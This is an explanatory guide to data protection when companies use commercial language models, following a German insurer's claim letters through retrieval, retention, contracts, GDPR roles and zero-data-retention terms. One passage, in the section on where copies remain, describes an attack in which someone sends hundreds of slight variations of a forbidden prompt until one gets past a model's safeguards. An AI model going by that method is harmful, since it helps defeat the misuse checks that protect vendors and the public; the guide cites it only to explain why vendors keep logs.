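# Using commercial language models on company data: privacy, auditing and data-protection rights

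## What happens to company data sent to a commercial language model?

A commercial language model is a text-generating AI system that a company rents. The company sends text over a network to someone else's computers, which run the model and send text back. Businesses use such models to summarise correspondence, search contracts, write code and answer customers. Much of that text is confidential, and a good deal of it is personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what a company may do with personal data.

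The prompt is everything the company sends in a request, including attached documents, and the output is everything the model returns. Inference means running a trained model on a prompt to produce an output. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's internal numbers. Inference does not change those numbers, so a model does not learn from a prompt unless somebody keeps the prompt and later trains the model on it.

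A German insurer, for example, might store its customers' claim letters in Frankfurt. A claims handler types, "What has Ms Weber told us about the burst pipe, and has she sent the plumber's invoice?" One of Ms Weber's four letters mentions that the mould has made her son's asthma worse, so the file holds health data about a child who is not a customer.

### Four parties and three ways to buy

The insurer is the first of four parties. The second provides the data platform where the insurer keeps the letters. A data platform, such as Snowflake or Databricks, is a service where a company stores and queries its data and from which it can call models. The third is the cloud provider (Amazon, Microsoft, Google), which owns the data centres that store the data or run the model. The fourth is the model vendor (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google), which developed the model. One firm, such as Google, can fill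 two of these roles in the same request.

A company can buy access in three ways:

- Directly from the vendor, whose own service receives the prompts.
- Through a cloud provider. Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers models from many vendors. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs each vendor's models in accounts that the vendor cannot enter.
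- Through a data platform, which relays the request. Snowflake sends requests for Claude to Bedrock, for GPT to Microsoft's Azure and for Gemini to Google's cloud. It also runs some open models on its own hardware.

The company that bills a customer for a model is not always the one that handles the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the processor, the body that handles personal data on the customer's instructions, for its own service, "Claude Platform on AWS" and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock, another AWS service, the processor is AWS. Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, with Anthropic as the processor for one and Google for the other. If an insurer tells its lawyers only that "we use Claude on AWS", they cannot tell whether Anthropic or AWS processes its data.

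The insurer here uses its data platform to reach Claude on Bedrock, which brings in all four parties.

### The request, step by step

A model cannot read a million letters for each query, so before anyone asks a question, the platform prepares them for retrieval, which means finding relevant company documents and adding them to the prompt. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual method. Software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks. A second, smaller model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the embedding with the text. Snowflake's *Cortex Search* describes a search service whose embeddings are 768 or 1,024 numbers long, and recommends chunks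 of at most about 385 English words. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embedding of "water came through the ceiling" is close to that of "burst pipe", although the two phrases share no words.

When the handler submits a question, the platform checks what she may see before it sends any data to the model. Snowflake says its platform first works out the permissions of her role, then masks sensitive columns, removes rows she may not read, checks that the company has approved the model, and checks whether the request may leave the region. It says this design means the model never receives anything the user could not see herself, however she words the question.

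The search index is an exception. Snowflake's *Query a Cortex Search Service* warns that searches run with the rights of the index's owner, not those of the person searching. Suppose the insurer hides its own employees' claims from their colleagues in the source table, and an administrator with full access then builds one index over all the letters. Any handler with permission to use that index can now find a colleague's claim. This is the intended behaviour, so the insurer has to plan around it, for instance by building separate indexes for separate groups. Other search services, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Search, can make a document's visibility depend on the user's identity as well as the application's role.

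Next, the platform turns the handler's question into numbers in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest. Text that is close in meaning isn't necessarily relevant. A letter about another customer's burst pipe is also close, and it can end up in the prompt unless the application filters by customer. The search can also fail to connect passages that belong together logically, because, as DSK notes, they may be too far apart in meaning.

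The platform then assembles the prompt from the question, the retrieved chunks and standing instructions such as "answer in German". The handler typed one line, but the platform may send several pages, including Ms Weber's address, her policy number and a mention of her son's asthma. Assistants built into data platforms can add more. Databricks lists table and column names, sample values, error messages and earlier questions among the things its assistants send to models.

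The prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the cloud provider, which runs the model. If the chosen model is not available in Frankfurt and the insurer's settings allow it, the request goes to another region, a process called cross-region inference. The letters affect only this answer and do not change the model. According to *AI in a nutshell 1* by the Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD), retrieved company data such as Ms Weber's letters should not reach other users of the model, including competitors, if the operator strictly separates its customers and configures the system accordingly.

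The summary comes back by the same path, and the handler pastes it into the claim file. The summary is also personal data. According to DSK, data subjects' rights apply to the prompt, the output, the source documents and the search database, wherever these contain personal data.

### Where copies may remain

Answering the question took seconds. Retention, meaning the keeping of prompts or outputs in durable storage afterwards, can last much longer, and it can happen in several places:

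- The application log. The chat tool keeps a history so that the handler can return to a conversation. If the insurer builds on the conversation threads that Snowflake provides, the default is 180 days, which the insurer can shorten.
- The search index. Snowflake writes the source text into a further table in the customer's account, with the embeddings beside it. The index catches up with changes on a schedule, about once a day in Snowflake's own example, so a letter that the insurer has corrected or deleted can turn up in searches for some time afterwards.
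- The cache. To avoid processing the same opening text twice, a provider can hold the result of the first pass. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour. What Anthropic holds is not the text but the model's intermediate numbers and a set of digital fingerprints, and it holds them in memory, not on disk.
- The platform log. Snowflake's *AI_OBSERVABILITY_EVENTS table* describes a table that automatically records conversations with the platform's AI agents, including the inputs and outputs of each step. Nobody can alter an entry, and only administrators with a particular role can delete one. Staff who can open the log see just the metadata unless an administrator grants them the full text.
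- The cloud log. A customer of Bedrock can record every request and response in full. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that this log is off by default and that, once on, it keeps its contents until the customer deletes the logging configuration. If the platform holds the account with AWS, the platform controls that switch.
- The cloud provider's abuse-monitoring store, where AWS looks for use that breaks the rules. Its contents depend on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only suspicious traffic for most OpenAI models, and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days.
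- The vendor log. On its own service Anthropic does not keep conversations by default, except for what it calls Covered Models, its most capable ones, where it requires 30 days. It may keep content that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years. Some customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs, subject to exceptions. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the automated checks that look for misuse.

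These arrangements can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that anyone using that model on Bedrock had to let AWS pass prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days, with human review. By late November, this sharing had ended. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the copy and conducts any review itself, and nothing goes to the vendor. The AWS help page on sharing data with vendors still states without qualification that Bedrock does not store inputs or outputs, which is no longer true of every model.

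With every option switched on, a letter that began as one row in a table can exist as text in six or more places. The central difficulty is that most of these copies have a legitimate purpose. The model needs the names, dates and medical details to produce a summary the handler can use, and the search needs an index. The insurer's security team needs a log to find out whether an employee has been reading a neighbour's file, and an auditor needs a record of what the model received and returned. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Detecting such attacks requires keeping the prompts long enough to compare them. Each safeguard therefore creates another copy of Ms Weber's letters, which the insurer must protect,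 account for and eventually erase. An insurer that refused all these safeguards would have less data to lose in a breach, but very little evidence to show a regulator who asked what had happened.

### Four promises that buyers confuse

Vendors, cloud providers and platform companies make four kinds of promise about company data: that nobody will train a model on it, that nobody will keep it, that no human will read it, and that it will not leave a region. Buyers who are given one of these promises tend to assume the other three. The insurer's request shows how much the promises differ.

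Anthropic undertakes never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission, and Snowflake states that neither it nor the vendors of the frontier models train on customer data. If a request containing Ms Weber's letters goes to Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, with cross-region inference allowed, no model is trained on the letters. But AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, its staff may read them, and the copy is stored in whichever region ran the model.

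If the insurer switches to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, AWS keeps nothing, whatever retention setting the customer has chosen, though the letters can still go abroad for processing. A no-retention promise covers only the company that makes it. The model vendors behind Databricks' assistants store no prompts, even for abuse monitoring, but Databricks itself stores the chats, and the managers of a shared agent can read other users' messages. A separate clause governs whether a platform may train on the copies it holds. Databricks' clause rules out training only for generative foundation models that it makes available to third parties.

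A provider can keep copies of company data even if it promises that no person will review them. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps suspicious traffic for automated analysis. It provides for human review only with the Claude models, though suspected images of child sexual abuse are a separate case. The insurer's letters could therefore be stored for a month, possibly in another country, without anyone opening them. A ban on human review also wouldn't prevent training on the data, because training doesn't require a person to read it. Providers that do allow human review usually set conditions. On its own service, Anthropic blocks staff from reading retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

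Data residency is a commitment about where data is stored or processed. The insurer can set its platform to use only Amazon's European regions, which would keep the letters in Europe, though not necessarily in Germany. If the model is Fable 5.2, AWS will still keep them there for up to 30 days and may read them, and a vendor allowed to train on them could do so without moving them out of Europe. The insurer also has to choose the restriction. Snowflake's guide gives "any region" as the default for accounts created after March 2026, but a comment in its sample code still describes cross-region processing as off by default. An administrator who trusted the comment and left the setting unchanged could be sending claim letters overseas.

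## Who is legally responsible for the personal data?

The insurer is legally responsible for Ms Weber's letters wherever they are sent. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The insurer is the controller because it chose to run a language model over its claim letters. The data platform handles the letters on the insurer's instructions, so it is the insurer's processor. AWS, which the platform engages in turn, is a subprocessor.

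Anthropic built the model but has no role under the GDPR as long as it receives none of the letters. If the insurer used Anthropic's own service, Anthropic would be the insurer's processor.

Companies cannot settle these roles by contract alone. Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing becomes the controller for that processing. Regulators therefore look at who makes the decisions. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) mentions an Austrian case about the tracking of schoolchildren. The authority found that Microsoft's US company, not the Irish subsidiary that handles EU contracts, controlled product development.

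The roles also determine who is liable for compensation. Ms Weber can claim it from a controller involved in unlawful processing, but from a processor only if the processor broke a rule meant for processors or acted outside its instructions.

### What the contract must contain

Article 28 requires a written contract between controller and processor, usually called a data processing agreement (DPA). It must describe the processing, including the types of data and the people concerned, and it must oblige the processor to:

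- act only on the controller's documented instructions
- bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality
- keep the data secure
- engage subprocessors only with the controller's approval, and on the same terms
- help the controller answer requests from data subjects
- help with security, breach notices and risk assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- supply proof of compliance and allow audits.

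In practice, customers rarely write the instructions themselves. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the agreement counts as instructions, as does whatever the customer sets in the configuration tools. Microsoft's *Products and Services Data Protection Addendum* (2025) also includes the product documentation. Under terms like these, an administrator who leaves a setting at its default has given an instruction, and the insurer is responsible for it.

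All the large vendors' agreements cover the Article 28 list, but they differ in the details. The table compares those two agreements with Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and the *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) of Mistral AI, the French model vendor.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral AI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New subprocessor | 15 days to object | 30 days to object | 10 days to object | 6 months' notice; 30 days for AI since May 2026 |
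| Notice of a breach | Within 48 hours | Without undue delay | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| Customer's own audit | Normally once in 12 months | Once a year; a summary of existing reports may replace it | One site visit a year, with 90 days' notice | Only if existing reports fall short; customer also pays for Microsoft's time |
| Deletion after the contract | Within 30 days, with exceptions | On the customer's instruction, unless the law requires storage | Data inaccessible after 30 days | 90 days to extract data, then up to 90 more |
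| Sensitive data | "None" | None intended | "None" | Whatever the customer includes |

Apart from the notice for AI subprocessors, Microsoft's column follows the version of April 2025. Microsoft issued a newer one in November 2026.

Terms on subprocessors can change soon after they are negotiated. According to PPC Land, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse spent three years negotiating with Microsoft over seven defects in its agreement, including poor notice of new subprocessors. In November 2025 the commissioner concluded that organisations could use Microsoft 365 in compliance with the GDPR. As part of the remedy, Microsoft agreed to give six months' notice of most new subprocessors. Six months later it cut the notice to 30 days for those that support AI. Customers can still keep a new AI subprocessor switched off for at least six months after the notice, but they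 need to know it is there, and Microsoft's *AI Subprocessors overview* says that some are on by default. A customer that objects can cancel without penalty only if it gives written notice before the notice period ends, and if the product belongs to a suite, it may have to cancel the whole suite.

The last row matters more to the insurer. The asthma of Ms Weber's son is health data, one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects most strictly. Anthropic's standard schedule lists "None" for the special categories it will process. OpenAI's allows only for sensitive data that a user includes unexpectedly, but an insurer should expect health details in claim letters. These schedules do not ban sending health data, but Article 28 requires the contract to state the types of data. An insurer that signs the standard form unchanged therefore has a contract that misdescribes what it sends, so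 it should ask for an amended schedule.

### Whether the insurer may use the letters at all

Even with a complete contract, the insurer needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 to process the data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not outweigh. For Ms Weber's data, the basis will usually be her insurance contract, because the insurer has to read her letters to settle her claim. Her son has no contract with the insurer, so the insurer would have to rely on its legitimate interests for most of the data about him in the file.

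Legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing data about Ms Weber's son's asthma. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the need to establish or defend a legal claim. The legal-claims exception probably covers the letter if Ms Weber is claiming for harm to her son's health, but it is much harder to use if she mentioned the asthma in passing and the claim is about a ceiling.

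Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not use data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible with it. Summarising the letters for the claims handler is still part of handling the claim. Using them to set Ms Weber's next premium, or letting a vendor train a model on them, is a new purpose, and the insurer would have to show that it is compatible with the original one or find a new legal basis.

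Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose needs, so the design of the retrieval step matters legally. The handler asked about a pipe and an invoice. A system that sends all four letters in full, including the mention of asthma, is harder to defend than one that sends only the relevant passages. However, filters will miss things, and a summary made from too little text can mislead the handler.

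### Is a vendor that looks for misuse still a processor?

A vendor's legal role is hardest to determine when it keeps prompts to look for misuse. A processor is supposed to work for its customer, but a vendor that checks whether a customer is preparing a cyberattack is working for itself and the public, possibly against the customer's wishes.

Anthropic holds that it remains a processor. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, as of July 2026, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review data from Covered Models (its most capable models), even if they have a zero data retention arrangement. Where that data comes through a cloud provider, Anthropic commits to processing it "on Customer's behalf", and the customer must confirm this to the cloud provider. OpenAI used to state the same position openly. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) included "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring"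 among the services it performed as a processor. The version in force since January 2026 drops the phrase and refers only to delivering the services.

Mistral AI takes the opposite view of its own role. Its customers agree that it is "authorized to process the Personal Data as Controller" for automated moderation, which includes monitoring for abuse in the requests that customers' software sends to its models. That monitoring is off for customers with zero data retention. Microsoft also accepts a controller's duties for some tasks, but these are billing, staff commissions, forecasting and financial reporting, which it carries out without reading customers' content. An older Microsoft guide, *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data*, also listed fighting fraud and cyberattacks, but Microsoft had removed them from the list by April 2025.

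In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted guidelines that support both sides. They allow a provider to design a standard service in advance, as long as the customer receives a detailed description and makes the final decision to use it. The insurer knows about the monitoring and can choose another model. Processors also have their own security duty, and some monitoring, such as spotting a stolen password, plainly protects the customer.

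But under the guidelines, only the controller may decide which data to process, for how long, and who may see it. With Covered Models, Anthropic makes all of these decisions, and its clause overrides retention terms that the customer had already agreed. Anthropic's stated aims include detecting state espionage and data extortion, which are mostly not the insurer's concern. Its deletion clause also suggests that it acts as a controller. Article 28 lets a processor keep data after the contract ends only where EU or national law requires storage, but Anthropic also keeps what is "necessary to combat harmful use of the Services".

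The processor label is therefore easy to defend for an automated check that stores no data. It is harder to defend for a 30-day copy that the customer cannot refuse, and hardest for flagged content that the vendor keeps for up to two years. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September that Anthropic was backing down on compulsory retention after businesses objected. Retention is still the default. AWS now holds the copy and conducts any review on Bedrock, so whether the processor label fits is also a question for AWS there.

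If the vendor is a processor, the monitoring is legally the insurer's own processing. The insurer therefore needs a lawful basis for it, must cover it in its privacy notice and risk assessment, and must deal with any request from Ms Weber about the stored copy. The insurer also keeps its contractual rights over that copy, including the right to audit, and the vendor may not reuse it for other purposes.

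If the vendor is a controller, the insurer is disclosing the letters to another company for that company's purposes. It needs a lawful basis for the disclosure and must tell Ms Weber who receives her data. The vendor then needs its own lawful basis, must answer her requests itself, and must tell her that it holds her data unless an exemption applies, for example because contacting her would take disproportionate effort. The insurer loses its right to instruct and audit the vendor. Her asthma is again the main obstacle, because none of the exceptions in Article 9 obviously covers a vendor's abuse monitoring. Calling the vendor a controller is in some ways more candid, but the insurer may then be unable to justify disclosing the health data, so a model without retention is safer for such letters.

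In Germany, section 203 of the criminal code also makes it an offence for staff of private health, accident and life insurers to reveal customers' secrets. Bechtle's *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*, a reseller's page, lists a special amendment in which Microsoft acknowledges such duties of secrecy. These insurers should look for an equivalent acknowledgement from every company in the chain.

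### Does replacing names with codes change the answer?

The insurer could replace "Ms Weber" with a code before the prompt leaves its systems and keep the key to itself. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on when data pseudonymised in this way counts as personal data.

The case, EDPS v SRB, began with the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. The SRB then passed comments to a contractor, Deloitte, without having told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU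 bodies, found a breach. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice later set aside the lower court's judgment.

According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the Court held that pseudonymised data may or may not be personal data for a recipient, depending on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the person. But Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the Court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's position as controller at the time of collection, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It was applying the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*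 points out that the GDPR defines personal data in identical words.

A model vendor could try to use the ruling to argue that some of the data it receives is not personal data. Suppose the insurer sends a table of claims with a code, a type of damage and an amount in each row. If the vendor has no realistic way to identify anyone, the table may not be personal data for the vendor, and the question of whether it is a processor or a controller would not arise for that table. The insurer can still link each row to a customer, so it keeps all its duties, including the duty to name recipients.

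Letters, however, can reveal who wrote them even with the name removed. Ms Weber's account of the burst pipe may contain her street, her plumber's name and her son's illness, and a reader could work out who she is from the combination. The vendor would also have to consider any other information it can reasonably obtain. The ruling therefore helps vendors much less with free text than it first appears to.

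The European Commission wants to write a version of this test into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would provide that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person. It would also:

- confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object
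- add an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out
- let controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection
- limit breach reports to high-risk cases and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

The exception for leftover sensitive data might help the insurer with the asthma, but it is less clear whether it would cover health details an insurer knowingly sends in a prompt. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition, which they said went beyond the Court's case law. The amendments become binding only if both the European Parliament and the Council adopt them, and a contract signed before then has to satisfy the current GDPR.

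### What a risk assessment turns up

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing. The DPIA describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to address them. Running a language model over thousands of letters containing health details very probably counts as high-risk processing. The EDPB published a standard DPIA template for consultation in March 2026.

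The best-known public example for an AI assistant comes from the Netherlands. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, had the consultancy Privacy Company assess Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from an organisation's own emails and documents. The assessment, published in December 2024, found four high risks:

- People who asked Microsoft for the data it held about their use of Copilot got incomplete answers.
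- Microsoft did not explain adequately what data it collected in running the service.
- It did not say how long it kept that data, so someone might later link coded records back to a person.
- Copilot could produce wrong statements about people, and users might act on them.

SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. The first three risks concern the records that a service generates about its users, which buyers seldom ask about. These risks have little to do with anyone reading prompts or training models on them.

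Microsoft then answered access requests more fully and published more about what it collects and for how long. In September 2025 SURF lowered its risk rating, leaving no high risks and two medium ones: inaccurate statements about people, and Microsoft's retention of some usage data for 18 months. SURF changed its advice from avoiding Copilot to using it with caution, under a clear internal policy. The changes improved the product for others too, but they took months of negotiation by a body that buys for a whole sector. A single insurer would find the same problems and have less power to get them fixed.

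### Customers outside the EU

An insurer with customers in other countries will find the same basic division there between the company that decides how personal data is used and the company that processes it on that company's behalf, although the names for these roles and some of the legal consequences differ.

- The UK kept the GDPR's roles after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets controllers process data for certain "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, without weighing them against the person's interests. A vendor that monitors as a controller could find that useful. A person who asks for their data is entitled only to what a reasonable and proportionate search finds.
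- California speaks of a "business" and its "service provider", and a business generally needs no lawful basis. Residents can instead see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale. To count as service providers, vendors accept limits on reuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to sell customers' personal data. State regulations let a service provider use the data to detect security incidents and fraud even if the contract is silent, which eases part of the monitoring problem.
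- Brazil has controllers and "operators", and ten lawful bases where the GDPR has six. An operator that breaks the law or ignores lawful instructions shares liability with the controller. People can demand a full account of their data within 15 days, against a month under the GDPR.
- India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 places its duties on the "data fiduciary", its term for a controller, and reaches processors mainly through their contracts. It relies on consent and a short list of permitted uses, with no general basis in legitimate interests, and it has no stricter category for health data. Under rules published in November 2025, most of these duties start in May 2027.

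## How long do vendors keep prompts and outputs?

On standard business terms, a vendor will usually delete Ms Weber's letters within 30 days and will not train a model on them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it keeps no prompts or outputs once it has answered. In either case, the vendor can keep the letters for longer if a law requires it, if they are flagged as a safety concern, or if a product feature needs to store them. In 2025, a US court stopped OpenAI from deleting many customers' data for about four months.

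### The standard business terms

The table covers requests that a company's own software sends through a vendor's API, the interface that programs use to reach a model. The entries come from the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and its description of its abuse monitoring.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
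|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms as of | 6 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 30 October and 23 November 2026 | Last revised 3 October 2025 |
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Only with permission or on instruction | Only with permission or on instruction |
| Default retention | Up to 30 days | None for most models; 30 days for Covered Models | Flagged prompts up to 90 days; all traffic up to 30 days for "Advanced AI" models | A sample of flagged traffic; no period given |
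| Who may review | OpenAI staff | A small group of approved reviewers | Authorised Google staff, for flagged prompts | Authorised Microsoft staff, for flagged traffic |
| How to get ZDR | OpenAI's approval | Anthropic's approval, for each organisation separately | Customer switches off or avoids each feature that stores data | Approval for "modified abuse monitoring" |
| What ZDR covers | Eligible API functions | Eligible API functions; Claude Code, its programming tool | Models on Google's Agent Platform, with exceptions | OpenAI's and other models that Microsoft hosts as its own service |

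OpenAI's 30-day retention period applies to its abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. OpenAI may keep these logs longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

Anthropic's default is less clear. Anthropic states in its API documentation that it does not keep conversations by default, but the setting that keeps them for 30 days is called "Standard data retention", and a help article presents ZDR as distinct from the default. If Anthropic never stored ordinary customers' conversations, it is not clear what most of them would gain from ZDR. It is safer for an insurer without a ZDR agreement to assume that its conversations will be kept for 30 days.

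Google's prompt logging depends on both the contract and the model. If the insurer accepted the standard online terms, Google may log suspicious prompts and keep them for up to 90 days. If the insurer signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, it is exempt from that logging by default. Google logs everything for models in its "Advanced AI" category, which includes the newest Claude and GPT models it resells.

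Microsoft's automated checks do not store prompts. If they find signs of abuse, Microsoft may store a sample for its staff to review. Staff open individual records from secured workstations after a manager approves access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), these staff also work there. Microsoft's privacy documentation gives no retention period for these samples. A reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025) put it at up to 30 days, but a forum reply is less reliable than a figure in the contract.

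The apps that employees type into follow separate rules, and ZDR rarely covers them. Anthropic excludes the Claude Team and Enterprise apps, Claude for Excel and the test area of its developer console from ZDR. If the insurer has ZDR for its claims software but a handler pastes a letter into the Claude app, the app's retention settings apply. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations, and OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Anthropic's Compliance API lets a company inspect its employees' use of Claude. The transcripts available there from sessions on employees' own machines are kept for six years unless the company has set a shorter period.

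### How zero data retention works

A model needs the text of a prompt only while it generates an answer. For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor's server decrypts the request and holds the text in memory during that time. Automated classifiers check the exchange for forbidden uses. The server then returns the answer and discards the text without ever writing it to a disk or database.

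According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks evaluate each interaction on its own, so they can miss the multi-request attacks that Anthropic cites to justify keeping data.

Vendors keep some information after a request ends. Anthropic keeps its classifier results, for example, and OpenAI keeps account, billing and usage data, which it does not count as customer content.

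Vendors also disagree about what counts as zero:

- Anthropic is strict about the label. It marks one feature, message threads, as ineligible for ZDR although it holds the threads encrypted, in memory only, for at most an hour after their last use.
- OpenAI treats a request as eligible even if its cache lasts up to 24 hours in storage on the machines that run the model. Like Anthropic's cache, it holds the model's intermediate numbers and not the text.
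- Google's Gemini models also cache customer data for up to 24 hours by default, partly on disk, but the customer can switch this off.
- For one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. It still describes these logs as meeting ZDR standards for customers with a master agreement, because the logs stay inside the customer's environment and no Google employee reviews them.

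All four companies say they offer zero data retention (ZDR), so asking only whether they do won't help a buyer choose between them. OpenAI also offers a weaker version, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which excludes customer content from abuse logs but still lets other features store the data they need.

### What falls outside it

Most of the exceptions exist because a feature cannot work without storage.

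- Uploaded files. A customer can upload a file once and refer to it in later requests, so the vendor has to hold it in between. OpenAI and Anthropic keep such files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date that the customer has set. If the insurer puts the same PDF directly into a request to Claude, ZDR covers it.
- Stored conversations. Some API functions keep the history so that the customer's software need not send it again each time. OpenAI's Responses function does this for 30 days by default, and ZDR switches it off. But ZDR has no effect on OpenAI's Conversations function, which keeps everything until the customer deletes it. Google's Interactions function stores conversations unless the developer sets an option called "store" to false.
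- Batch and background jobs. In a batch, the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, so the answers have to wait somewhere. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days and OpenAI until the customer deletes them. When a single long request runs in the background, OpenAI writes the response to disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can fetch it.
- Code execution. When Claude runs program code on Anthropic's servers, the code and its files sit in a container, a sealed-off workspace, and Anthropic may keep that data for up to 30 days.
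- Output schemas. A company can make the model answer in a fixed form, such as claim number, date and amount. Anthropic compiles that form into rules for the model and caches it for up to 24 hours after its last use, which saves compiling it again. The cache contains no prompts or outputs. However, a developer who lists the policyholders' names as permitted values has put personal data into it.
- Search tools. When Gemini looks something up with Google Search, Google stores queries derived from the prompt for up to three days. With Google Maps it stores prompts and outputs for 30 days. It uses both stores for debugging, and a customer who uses these tools cannot turn the storage off.
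- Beta products. In June 2026 Anthropic's help article still excluded these from ZDR unless the customer had agreed otherwise. The newer version sends customers to a list of eligible features. Microsoft warns that features in preview may follow different privacy practices. Neither company gives a reason, but a feature still in development may not have settled what it stores.
- Images of possible child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps any that its classifier flags, for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material.
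- Flagged text and legal duties. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged content applies to ZDR customers too, and Anthropic keeps whatever the law obliges it to keep.

A developer can send data outside ZDR without noticing. Anthropic lets ZDR customers use ineligible features, and treats doing so as a choice to give up ZDR for that data. For accounts set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, it blocks most ineligible features and returns an error. The insurer would have to build that safeguard itself, for example by routing all its requests through software that refuses file uploads and batches.

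OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers flag.

### When a court overrides the deletion policy

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that their AI systems infringed its copyright. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, and OpenAI was deleting some of them under its normal policy. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

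The order covered API customers without ZDR and ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, although OpenAI sold Team to businesses. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who used ZDR. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for ZDR customers. It did store Enterprise conversations, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them, which another judge might have decided differently.

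If the insurer had been using OpenAI's API on default terms that summer, OpenAI would have kept prompts containing Ms Weber's letters well beyond 30 days. OpenAI's terms allowed this because the 30-day limit does not apply when the law requires longer storage. Article 28 of the GDPR also has an exception for legally required storage, but it covers only EU or member-state law, not a US court order. In its published answers to customers, OpenAI said it had to comply with the order while it appealed, but did not say whether the order broke the GDPR.

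The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to save new data. That duty ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to keep what it had saved from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but it had to keep the rest. It also had to continue saving new logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users were. Some of those domains are Spanish, so the deletion policy remained suspended for a few European organisations.

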